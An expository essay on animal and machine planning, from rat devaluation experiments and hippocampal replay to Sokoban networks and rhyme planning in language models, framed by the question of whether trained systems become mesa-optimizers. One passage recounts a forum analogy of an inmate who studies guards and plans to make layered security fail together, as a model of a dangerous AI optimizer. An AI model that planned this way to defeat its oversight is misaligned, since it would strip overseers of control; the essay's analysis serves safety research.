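An experiment could use that difference. Suppose an ant at feeder A knows two other feeders, B at 50 metres and C at 70. A trench that can't be seen from A blocks the direct path to B, and walking round it makes the trip 90 metres. The ant has come across the trench on trips from its nest, but has never walked from A to B or from A to C. It will set off for B if it compares only stored distances, but for C if it compares the two trips by combining what it knows about the trench with where the feeders are. The experimenters would have to repeat this with different layouts and new ants,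 because a few ants might choose C by chance or from a simple tendency to avoid the direction of the trench.

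## Animals that plan: what planning adds and where it pays

Psychologists have long given rats a simpler version of the ants' test. A rat learns that an action leads to a certain result, and separately learns that the result is no longer worth having. A rat that plans can combine the two facts and stop at once, whereas a rat acting out of habit has to repeat the action and get the unwanted result before it stops.

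Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. They then made some rats averse to the earned food and the others averse to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the rats ate sucrose pellets and became ill from an injection of lithium chloride. When the rats returned to the lever, which now delivered nothing, those averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

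Both groups had acquired similarly strong aversions, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. Because the lever delivered nothing during the test, the rats couldn't discover then that pressing it now brought something nasty.

A toy calculation shows why a habit fails this test. In this model, a habit is a single stored number for pressing the lever, which starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the reward's value after each press. If the food is worth 1, the number reaches about 0.96 after thirty presses. The illness happens away from the lever, so the number is still 0.96 when the rat returns. It will fade as presses go unrewarded, but equally fast in both groups. A planner multiplies the chance that pressing brings food by the food's current value. If pressing always brings food and the food's value has dropped from 1 to −1, pressing is worth −1, and doing nothing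 is better.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for a devalued food, but after extensive training they typically keep pressing, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) models this change as a sensible trade-off, since habits are quick, while working out the consequences of an action is slower but more accurate. A rat that has pressed the same lever hundreds of times has little to gain from working out the consequences again.

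### Two kinds of control in one brain

Practice doesn't erase the rat's knowledge of what the lever does. In *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats* (2003), Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau damaged either the prelimbic or the infralimbic area, which are next to each other at the front of the brain. Rats with prelimbic damage ignored the change in the food's value even after limited training, while rats with infralimbic damage stayed sensitive to it even after extensive training. This result doesn't show whether the rats with infralimbic damage had failed to form a habit or had formed one that no longer controlled them. But in *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats* (2003), the same researchers found that switching off the infralimbic area in overtrained rats brings goal-directed pressing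 back, so the habit had been overriding knowledge the rats still had.

So we can't sort whole species into those that plan and those that act from habit. The same rat can press the same lever out of habit or because it is planning to get food, and an observer can't tell which by watching it before the food loses its value.

This test requires very little planning. The rat only has to compare pressing with not pressing, one step ahead, and part of the effect may not involve planning at all. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and in the last session rewarded them with sugar solution. Half the rats got lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the others got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no reward available, the rats that had got it immediately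 performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as much.

A planner would have cut back on the first action as well, because it was useful only as a step towards the second. In a follow-up experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness did so. Balleine and colleagues conclude that actions close to the food depend directly on a learned reaction to it, while earlier actions depend on a value that the rat learns by tasting the food. A rat may therefore avoid a lever because it predicts a bad result, or because the lever has become unpleasant through its link with the food.

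### Looking ahead in the hippocampus

Edward Tolman, who proposed the cognitive map, noticed in the 1930s that rats often pause at a fork in a maze and look each way before choosing. He suggested that they were trying out the options mentally, as Osvath and Johansson (2024) recount in *A short natural history of mental time travels*. Rats pause when deliberation would be useful. According to *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* (2021), rodents do it early in learning, or when the options are nearly equal, or when the rewards have changed. They stop once a simple rule such as "always turn left at this cue" works.

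Tolman could only watch the rat's head, but neuroscientists can now record from *place cells*, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire mainly when the animal is in a particular spot. By recording many of them at once, researchers can work out which place the cells represent. *The hippocampus and exploration* (2012) describes an experiment in which Adam Johnson and David Redish did this with rats in a maze. Usually the cells represented the rat's own position. But when the rat stood still at the choice point where a mistake mattered most, cells for other places fired in a coordinated way, and the position they represented moved down the paths ahead.

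The look-ahead can be very fast. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that activity in the rat hippocampus alternated between two upcoming paths, representing each for about an eighth of a second at a time.

These recordings show that a rat's brain represents places the rat has not yet reached, including places on paths it may never take. Neither the bacterium's methylation nor the wasp's routine requires such representations. But planning also requires the brain to score the paths and use the scores in choosing, and the evidence for that is weaker. *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths* (Neuroscience News) reports that the alternation grew stronger as the rats approached the decision point but didn't appear to control their choices directly.

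Some studies link look-ahead to choice. In *replay*, place cells fire in rapid sequence, as if the animal were running a path. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* reviews an experiment in which rats that had learned a two-choice maze were more likely to replay the correct path than the wrong one just before choosing. In another experiment, the goal moved every day, so the rats often had to reach it from a starting point they hadn't used with that goal. Their replays tended to start where the rat was and end at the new goal. The rat had not yet practised such a route, so habit couldn't supply it.

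Other results are harder to interpret. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023), rats chose between arms of a maze, some of which gave them shocks. Nearly all of their replays happened at the reward site between trials, and very few at the choice points. One rat twice replayed a path up a shock arm and then took the safe arm. The replay may have failed to predict the choice, or the rat may have considered the shock arm and rejected it. Unless researchers can measure how the brain evaluates a path, the same replay can count for or against planning.

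It is also hard to show that looking ahead affects what an animal does. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (2024) points out that what an animal intends to do, and what it has done before, affect what it replays. A replay that matches the next choice could therefore be a by-product of a decision the animal has already made. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012) found in *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* that rats with hippocampal damage choose less accurately in a spatial task. But the damage may also impair their memory of where things are, so their errors don't show how much looking ahead contributes.

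The sweeps appear early in learning and then disappear, as Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016) note in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*. With practice, rats in the lever experiments also became less sensitive to the value of the food. Results from two quite different methods suggest that rats often plan at first and then rely on habit.

### When does planning help prey escape?

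If habits are faster than planning and often work as well, there must be some reason for an animal to keep the ability to plan. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, looked for one by simulating prey that had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 cells to reach safety. The predator started at a random position, headed for the prey three quarters of the time and moved randomly otherwise. On average, it was one and a half times as fast as the prey.

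Before every move, the planning prey simulated sequences of its own moves and the predator's replies, then chose a move that tended to turn out well. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which the game-playing program AlphaZero also uses. The search builds a tree of possible futures, plays out each new branch with random moves, and returns more often to branches that have gone well so far. Mugan and MacIver let the prey simulate between 1 and 5,000 states before each move. With four directions to choose from, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences of six moves, so even with 5,000 states the prey could look only about six moves ahead, while safety was at least fourteen moves away.

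The prey that relied on habit picked a whole path from a library and followed it to the end, wherever the predator went. Each time a path brought it to safety, the prey updated that path's score, and it was more likely to choose paths with higher scores.

In the first simulations, which represented open water, the grid was empty and the prey could see between one and five cells ahead. Seeing further improved survival for prey that simulated 1,000 or 5,000 states, but not significantly for those that simulated only 100. However, habit did about as well as the deepest planning at every visual range, because nearly all successful escapes followed the same simple route along the edges of the grid.

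Mugan and MacIver then added obstacles and let the prey see any distance unless something was in the way. They measured clutter by its entropy:

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of cells that contain obstacles. Entropy is 0 for an empty grid and would be 1 if obstacles filled half of it. The researchers generated 20 grids at each of ten levels of clutter.

| Clutter | Entropy | Share of cells with obstacles | Survival |
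|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.0–0.3 | 0–5% | No significant difference between habit and planning |
| Middling | 0.4–0.6 | 8–15% | Planning clearly better |
| High | 0.7–0.9 | 19–32% | No significant difference between habit and planning |

A very cluttered grid has only a few ways through, so the same paths keep working. With moderate clutter, the prey has several good routes, and the best one depends on what the predator does next. The planning prey hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and lured the predator the wrong way, none of which works as a fixed sequence of moves.

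The planners' advantage depended on seeing far. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the planners' sight in the grids with the greatest variety of escape routes, they did no better than prey that could see further and relied on habit. The short-sighted planners often didn't know where the predator was, so they had to plan against an average of all the places it might be.

Mugan and MacIver also simulated prey that followed habits in poorly connected parts of the grid and planned when they entered areas with many onward routes. These prey survived about as often as prey that planned at every step. Rats also tend to pause and look around where a confined path opens onto several others.

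Mugan and MacIver compared the gaps between obstacles in their grids with those in real habitats, and found that the grids where planning had the largest advantage resembled savanna, with its patches of open ground and cover. Open water and coral reefs resembled the grids where habit was good enough. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning became more valuable to vertebrates after some of them moved onto land about 380 million years ago and could see about a hundred times farther.

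The simulations support a narrower claim. Mugan and MacIver built the library of habits from the planner's own successful escapes at 5,000 states, so that the two kinds of prey would start with the same knowledge. The habit-following prey therefore never had to discover a good path. Their tie with the planners in simple settings shows that a routine can be good enough once something has found it, but not that trial and error would have found it.

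Other design choices favoured the planner. It had a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves, which no wild animal has. A planner with a wrong model could do much worse, like the heating controller that underestimated how fast its house lost heat. The simulation also left out the time and energy that planning takes, although the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead.

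The comparison also leaves out the kind of fixed routine that most animals use, which responds to changing conditions. Even a bacterium changes course when conditions get worse, but the habit-following prey never reacted to the predator after setting off. A rule such as "if you can see the predator, get behind the nearest obstacle" requires no prediction, and it might have closed much of the gap between habit and planning in moderately cluttered environments. The result therefore shows that planning beats rigid sequences in those environments, but not that it beats every fixed routine.

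### Did planning evolve more than once?

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 325 million years ago. Osvath and Johansson argue that the two groups evolved similar abilities separately, after each became warm-blooded. Warm-blooded animals have at least twenty times as many neurons as cold-blooded land vertebrates of the same size, and eat roughly ten times as much food. Osvath and Johansson think these animals needed to simulate where food might be in order to find enough of it. Mugan and MacIver give a different explanation, though both could be right. They think mammals probably first planned routes around stable things, such as a predator's den or an insect nest, and only later planned against moving opponents.

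The case that birds and mammals evolved planning separately depends partly on whether reptiles can plan. If lizards can't, their common ancestor with birds and mammals probably couldn't either. But researchers have done few comparative studies of reptiles, and Osvath and Johansson say it is uncertain whether any living species has precursors of planning. Birds and mammals also inherited a hippocampus from much earlier vertebrates, so neither group evolved planning entirely from scratch.

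The behavioural evidence also has problems. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans save tools for later. The apes first learned to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. Then they could see the apparatus but not use it, and could choose from suitable and unsuitable tools before keepers moved them to another room. When they returned an hour later, they brought a suitable tool more often than expected by chance. One orangutan and one bonobo also did this after a whole night.

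The sceptical reading is that the apes kept the tool without thinking of the future, because it had led to food before and so had become attractive. Johan Lind tested this in 2018 by simulating the experiment with a model that learns only by association. In the model, value spreads backwards from the food to the actions that lead to it, including picking up the tool. The simulated animal saved tools much as the apes had, and Lind got a similar match for a later experiment with ravens. His result shows that these experiments can't establish foresight in apes and ravens, though the animals may still have it.

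In an experiment with western scrub-jays, learning by reward was a less likely explanation for the birds' behaviour. These members of the crow family store food and recover it later. In 2007 Caroline Raby, Nicola Clayton and colleagues shut jays in two different rooms on alternate mornings. The jays always got breakfast in one room and never in the other. In the evenings they got powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't store. One evening the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole nuts, and the birds stored more of them in the room without breakfast. This was their first chance to store anything there, so no earlier reward could have taught them to do it.

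A jay might prefer to store food in places where it has been hungry. To rule this out, the researchers ran a second experiment in which both rooms provided breakfast, but each had a different food. The jays tended to store each food in the room that didn't usually provide it. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis replied that jays might have an evolved tendency to spread each kind of food around. That tendency would have the same result as planning a varied breakfast, just as the squirrel's urge to hoard has the same result as planning for winter.

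Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia*, which hunt other spiders, are surprising candidates for planning. Mugan and MacIver say that, among invertebrates, the evidence of planning is best for jumping spiders and cephalopods, such as octopuses, and note that both have unusually sharp sight. In the 1990s Michael Tarsitano and Robert Jackson put *Portia* on a raised platform from which it could see prey and two walkways, only one of which led to the prey. The spiders had to climb down and lose sight of the prey to reach either walkway, but most chose the one that led to it.

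Tarsitano and Richard Andrew later recorded where the spiders looked before setting off, and proposed a simpler explanation than a mental map. The spider runs its gaze along a walkway and turns back when it meets a gap, so it ends up looking mostly at the unbroken route. It can then walk towards the part it last looked at. This would be a fixed rule for moving the eyes, but it is also a little like a search, because the spider can reject a route without walking along it. The spider relies on the scene in front of it where a planner would use an internal world model, so the method would fail for a route the spider can't see.

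None of these three experiments is decisive alone, but together with the recordings from rats, they make it likely that some kind of planning evolved in more than one lineage. The evidence is by far the strongest for mammals.

### Planning for what selection never met

People can change what they do because of something they are told. In one experiment, de Wit and colleagues taught 74 students to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. They then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come from that side. Natural selection had not prepared the students for foot pedals and electrodes, and they had never safely ignored the signal. But someone who understands what the pedals are for can still work out that one of them is now useless.

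De Wit and colleagues tried to make people fail this test by overtraining them, which works with rats. Students who practised for 99 trials responded no more habitually than those who practised for 6. Four other experiments also failed, including two attempts to repeat the only earlier study that had succeeded. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three more failures with a different test, in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People still adjusted to the change after three days of practice.

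People may still have habits. A few days in a laboratory may be too short for one to form, and participants who know they are in an experiment may pay unusual attention. The test can also mistake planning for habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a person may keep working for an outcome because it hasn't really lost its value.

Brain recordings suggest how people make such adjustments. *The roles of online and offline replay in planning* (2020) describes an experiment in which people learned to move between images to collect rewards. The researchers then told them that the rewards had changed and let them rest. Afterwards, only 14 percent of the moves they favoured were the same as before, compared with 53 percent after other breaks. During the rest, their brain activity replayed the moves they were about to adopt, though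 the effect was small. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (2023), Wimmer, Liu and colleagues found that people replayed possible future paths more strongly before a choice when planning was more useful.

People also search with their eyes, somewhat as *Portia* does. Before crossing a virtual maze, people in one study looked at the goal and then often swept their gaze backwards along the route they would take. *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation* (2022) suggests that this may reflect depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it goes before trying another. Unlike the spider, people can also search for a route across a city they can't see.

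### Do people meet the strict definition?

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their example of mesa-optimizers. But Matthew Barnett argued in a 2019 forum post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, that humans clearly don't meet the strict definition, which requires both an internal search and an explicit objective.

Barnett thinks most human behaviour comes from heuristics. He estimates that a person making a decision usually considers three or four alternatives at most, so most of the selection happens in the heuristics that suggest those alternatives. He also sees little reason to believe that the brain compares even these few against an explicit objective, by which he means one that someone could easily extract. He predicts that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain will be very difficult.

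His first point doesn't disqualify people, because a search through four candidates is still a search, and good chess programs also use heuristics to avoid considering most moves. His point about the objective is stronger, and the rats with the chain and the lever support it. Their aversion to sugar affected one action but not the one before it, which would be strange if a single stored objective governed both. Rats seem to have many separate values, some of which change only through tasting. People are probably partly like this too, although they can also revise a value when somebody tells them something.

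A commenter on Barnett's post replied that the brain's objective might lie in the connections of a neural network, and that this shouldn't disqualify people just because it isn't written in symbols. Barnett answered that he was only applying the definition as it stood. He is right about that, but then the disagreement is about what "explicit" means rather than about brains.

Other participants wanted a looser definition, under which a system has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well. Dennett called this approach the *intentional stance*. A researcher who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and cared more that their goals can differ from the criterion they were selected on. The looser definition includes people. It is enough for an argument about dangerous goals, but like other definitions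 based on behaviour, it can't show whether selection has produced a search.

Another participant suggested asking whether any substantial part of a system's behaviour comes from explicit optimization. The participant imagined a prison with three inmates. Alice thinks about escape all the time. Carol never does, though she would walk through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day, but spends half an hour gathering information about the guards and half an hour working on a plan. If the prison has five layers of security that each fail a tenth of the time, Carol has a one in 100,000 chance of finding all five open, while Bob, like Alice, will look for a way to make them fail together.

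People, and perhaps rats, seem best described as running on habits and heuristics most of the time and searching when something important or unfamiliar comes up. There is fairly good evidence that the human brain does partial search, but poor evidence that it has a single explicit objective. People therefore meet the search requirement of the strict definition some of the time, and may never fully meet the requirement for an explicit objective.

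Barnett's opponents and supporters agreed that the choice of definition affects how researchers look for danger in AI systems. If every optimizer kept its objective in one readable place, researchers could try to find and check it. One participant doubted that this would work on a system like Bob, which could be just as dangerous without such a place.

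## Trained neural networks: heuristics in some, planning in others

Neuroscientists have trouble showing that a path replayed in a rat's brain affects what the rat does next. Neural networks are easier to study, because researchers can read every number inside one, change some of them and run it again. Such experiments show that gradient descent, like natural selection, has produced both systems that follow fixed routines and systems that plan.

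An image classifier is a fixed routine that passes a photograph, represented as a list of numbers, through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function. The last layer gives each label a score. If a toy classifier scores "dog" at 3.4 and "cat" at 2.1, the usual conversion to probabilities makes a dog about 79 percent likely, and the program prints "dog".

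The network computes all the scores together from the same picture and picks the highest. This differs from a search because the network doesn't predict what would follow from each answer. If it has learned to treat snow as a sign of a dog, its weights raise the score for "dog" when the background is white. It does the same arithmetic for easy and hard pictures, and running it again on the same picture gives the same scores.

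### A network that pushes boxes

The best evidence of planning comes from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The usual research version has four boxes, four targets and eight by eight squares to move in. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. If that corner isn't a target, the player has lost the level, perhaps many moves before this becomes obvious.

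In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game using only reward. The network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. Gradient descent increased the probability of actions that led to more reward. Nobody gave the network a model of the game or a search procedure, which is why the training is called model-free.

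The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one move to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Three layers update it, running three times before every move.

After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. A network with a built-in module for simulating future moves solved 84 percent. Two networks without memory, which choose each move in a single pass, solved 96 and 92 percent. The recurrent network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate dropped by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven.

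Guez and colleagues then made trained networks stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This improved their performance on levels of medium difficulty by about 5 percent. The board doesn't change while the network waits, so the gain must come from the extra computation. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't laid out like a board, didn't improve.

Waiting helps because information spreads through most of the network's calculations one square at a time, so a long route takes several rounds to work out. The network normally has to move after nine layer updates, whether or not it has found a complete route, and it can't undo a mistaken first push. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit of waiting appears within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones,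 presumably because the network learns to solve the medium levels without extra time.

Guez and colleagues deliberately defined planning by behaviour, as the ability to cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. If the question is whether training produces a search, the definition should exclude that network unless the imitation also searches. Some fixed routines also benefit from extra time. For example, a network that needed ten rounds just to measure the distance from each box to the nearest wall would play better if given extra time before moving.

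### Reading a plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. For each square on the board, they wanted to know from which direction, if any, the player would next step onto it, and in which direction, if any, the player would next push a box off it.

They tried to read the answers from the network's memory with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that multiply the network's internal numbers by weights and add them up. Each of the smaller probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square and had just 160 weights, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. These probes predicted the player's future moves far better than probes that received the board instead of the memory. Their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from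 boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions better.

A route that can be read from the network's memory could still be a by-product, as with replay in rats. To test this, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then edited the network's memory, adding the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

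The stored route affects what the network does. After edits to the last layer, the network solved the level by the player's long route 98.8 percent of the time, and by the box's long route 80.6 percent of the time. With random patterns of similar size, the rates were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

There is less evidence here that the network evaluates its routes. Bush and colleagues show examples in which a route forms, turns out to be blocked and gives way to another. These examples are suggestive, but they don't show why the network abandons a route. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a memoryless network of the type that had solved 96 percent of levels. A single pass from input to output therefore doesn't rule out planning, since successive layers can carry out successive steps of a search.

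### How the plan grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Their network stores 96 numbers for every square of the board. Each number belongs to a different channel, which has one value for every square, and 59 of the 96 channels hold planned moves. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that if a box is there, the player will push it right.

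The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets put positive values in the channels next to them.
2. Other weights extend these values a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, with a preference for straight lines.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked route and erase its last few moves, so that another route can grow.
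4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Suppose, for illustration, that at a junction "up" has a value of 0.8 and "right" has 0.6. The network extends the upward route until it runs into a wall. Negative values then spread back from the wall and lower "up" to 0.3, so the network switches to the route on the right. Taufeeque and colleagues observed this kind of backtracking in a level of 20 by 20 squares. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it.

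They also erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

This explanation also helps people fix some of the network's failures, as a good explanation should. The network fails on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares because its plans fade as they get longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend the plans by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25 without further training. Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar channels and extension weights, so the mechanism wasn't a fluke of one training run.

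The weights that extend a route encode where a box ends up after a push, and the negative values encode the fact that walls block it. Together they form part of a world model, which the network learned even though its training was model-free. The network can drop a bad route before moving a box, whereas a bacterium has to swim in a direction to find out that it is bad.

### What are the candidates, and where is the objective?

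To count as an optimizer in the strict sense, the network needs candidates to search through and an explicit objective. Its candidates are partial routes. It extends several at once and drops some, while the rest compete. It doesn't list complete plans, just as a chess program doesn't work through complete games.

The objective is harder to find. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the values in the path channels serve as the objective, because they start positive at targets, turn negative at obstacles and determine which route the network keeps. They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, and therefore that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist.

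However, the same number represents both a planned push and how promising that push is. That number also doesn't match the reward, because training penalized every step and a shorter route should therefore score higher. The researchers tested this on a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route to the target. When they started the network off with each route two squares short of complete, it chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, not because it measures their length.

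The network does have a separate output that estimates future reward, but the training program uses it to adjust the weights. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes this estimate by counting the squares in its plan. If so, the estimate depends on the plan. There is no sign that the network uses the estimate to choose between routes.

The network meets the whole definition if an objective counts as "explicitly represented" when a value decides between routes, but not if the objective has to be a separate rule that someone could extract and apply to any plan. The argument about human brains depended on the same distinction. The evidence for search is much stronger than the evidence for a separate objective, and the evidence for search is enough to show that gradient descent can produce a planner from reward alone.

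The engineers did help by choosing a memory shaped like the board and layers that run repeatedly. A version with an ordinary, flat memory solved only 74 percent of levels. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. The network seems to combine a real search with heuristics that nobody fully understands.

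### Foragers that may or may not plan

In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks in a setting closer to an animal's. Their agent lives in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares, and sees only 9 by 11 squares at a time. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The cows it eats run out locally, so it has to leave a feeding place and come back later.

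In a new landscape, the trained agents first walked in widening loops around their starting point. Later they returned by direct routes to places where they had found food. They preferred places where they had eaten less often and avoided those where they had met more predators. Networks without memory did much worse.

The researchers are right to call this only "planning-like", because a fixed routine could produce it: remember each feeding place, lower its score for every meal and predator there, and walk towards the place with the highest score. Like the wasp's feeding schedule, this routine needs a good memory but no prediction of what will happen on the way.

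The researchers also tested whether they could read the agent's future position from the network's memory. Even a clear success wouldn't settle whether the agent plans, since the memory of an agent that always walks the same route also contains information about where it will be next. Researchers would learn more from an experiment like the one in Sokoban, in which they look for stored routes, change one, and check whether the agent takes the new route.

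The networks in ForageWorld had no built-in world model, but some of them did not learn from reward alone. A second training objective taught them to track their own position by penalizing them for misjudging it. Agents trained without this objective did worse in large landscapes, but not in small ones.

An agent can also perform well while predicting poorly, even if it was built to predict. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied three kinds of agent with a built-in component for predicting the results of actions, using simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Two kinds could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the agents worked from images of the cart and pole, the predictions of all three kinds drifted within 0.6 seconds of simulated time from what actually happened.

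The two successful kinds may have learned shortcuts that work without accurate predictions, or other parts of the network may have made up for the errors. An agent built with a world model can therefore succeed mostly without it, while the Sokoban network learned part of a world model even though it wasn't built with one.

### Does a language model choose its rhyme in advance?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs through all its layers once, which is called a forward pass. Later passes can use the internal numbers from earlier ones through units called attention heads. In its main training, the model only has to predict the next token of existing text, so it isn't obvious that it would prepare for words further ahead.

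Rhyming poems are a good test of planning, because a poet who waits until the last word to choose a rhyme may have written a line that no rhyming word fits. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

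To see how it got there, the researchers approximated part of the model with 30 million *features*, components that often correspond to one recognizable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word in 70 percent of cases.

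These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the features may have failed to capture the planned word.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, and must also cause it to write something beforehand that prepares for that word. Reading a future word from the model's internal numbers isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and has no need to plan.

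The simplest test uses "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The models tested were from the Qwen3 family and had 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The two smallest always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it. When a model had wrongly written "a", strengthening its features for the planned word made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights.

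Couplets gave a different result. Strengthening the features for a new rhyme made the larger models end the second line with that rhyme about 40 percent of the time, and it also changed the middle of the line. But the new middle was no more likely than the old one to lead to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models represent the rhyme in advance but mostly don't prepare for it. Near the end of the line, the model retrieves the sound from the previous line and selects a word that fits.

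Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They tested 23 models and call this kind of planning universal, starting at 1 billion weights. In one test, they gave each model the second line of a couplet it had written, without the first line or the last word, and had it complete the line. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been leading up to it.

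Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so a difference between models can't fully explain their different results. Their standards also differ. Maar and colleagues count any preparation above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen required the altered line to suit the new rhyme better than the original line did. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them, so their changes may have been too limited to produce a well-prepared line. In Maar and colleagues' test, a first line about a dark night could lead to a second line about stars, which makes "light" a likely ending even if the model never planned it. Maar and colleagues also propose a better test, which compares lines that follow the same first line but aim at different rhymes, because this keeps the topic fairly constant.

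In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where the information about the rhyme is when the model uses it. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the internal numbers at the line break. They then replaced those numbers with numbers from a poem with a different rhyme. They did the same at the last word of the first line. The table shows how often replacing the numbers in all layers switched the second line to the other rhyme.

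| Model | Numbers replaced at the last word | Numbers replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only the largest Gemma model used what it had stored at the line break. The others stored the information there too, but relied on the last word of the first line throughout. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the largest Gemma model. The percentages are rough, since they come from five pairs of prompts, but the gap between the largest Gemma model and the others is too wide to be chance.

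This helps explain the disagreement. If a line ends in "fright", the model's activations at that word encode the sound "-ight". Changing that sound changes the rhyme, which Maar and colleagues treat as changing a plan. But the sound is also a property of a word already in the text, and the model can retrieve it when it produces the rhyme. "Rabbit" doesn't appear in the line about the carrot, so finding it in the activations at the line break is much better evidence that the model had picked a word in advance.

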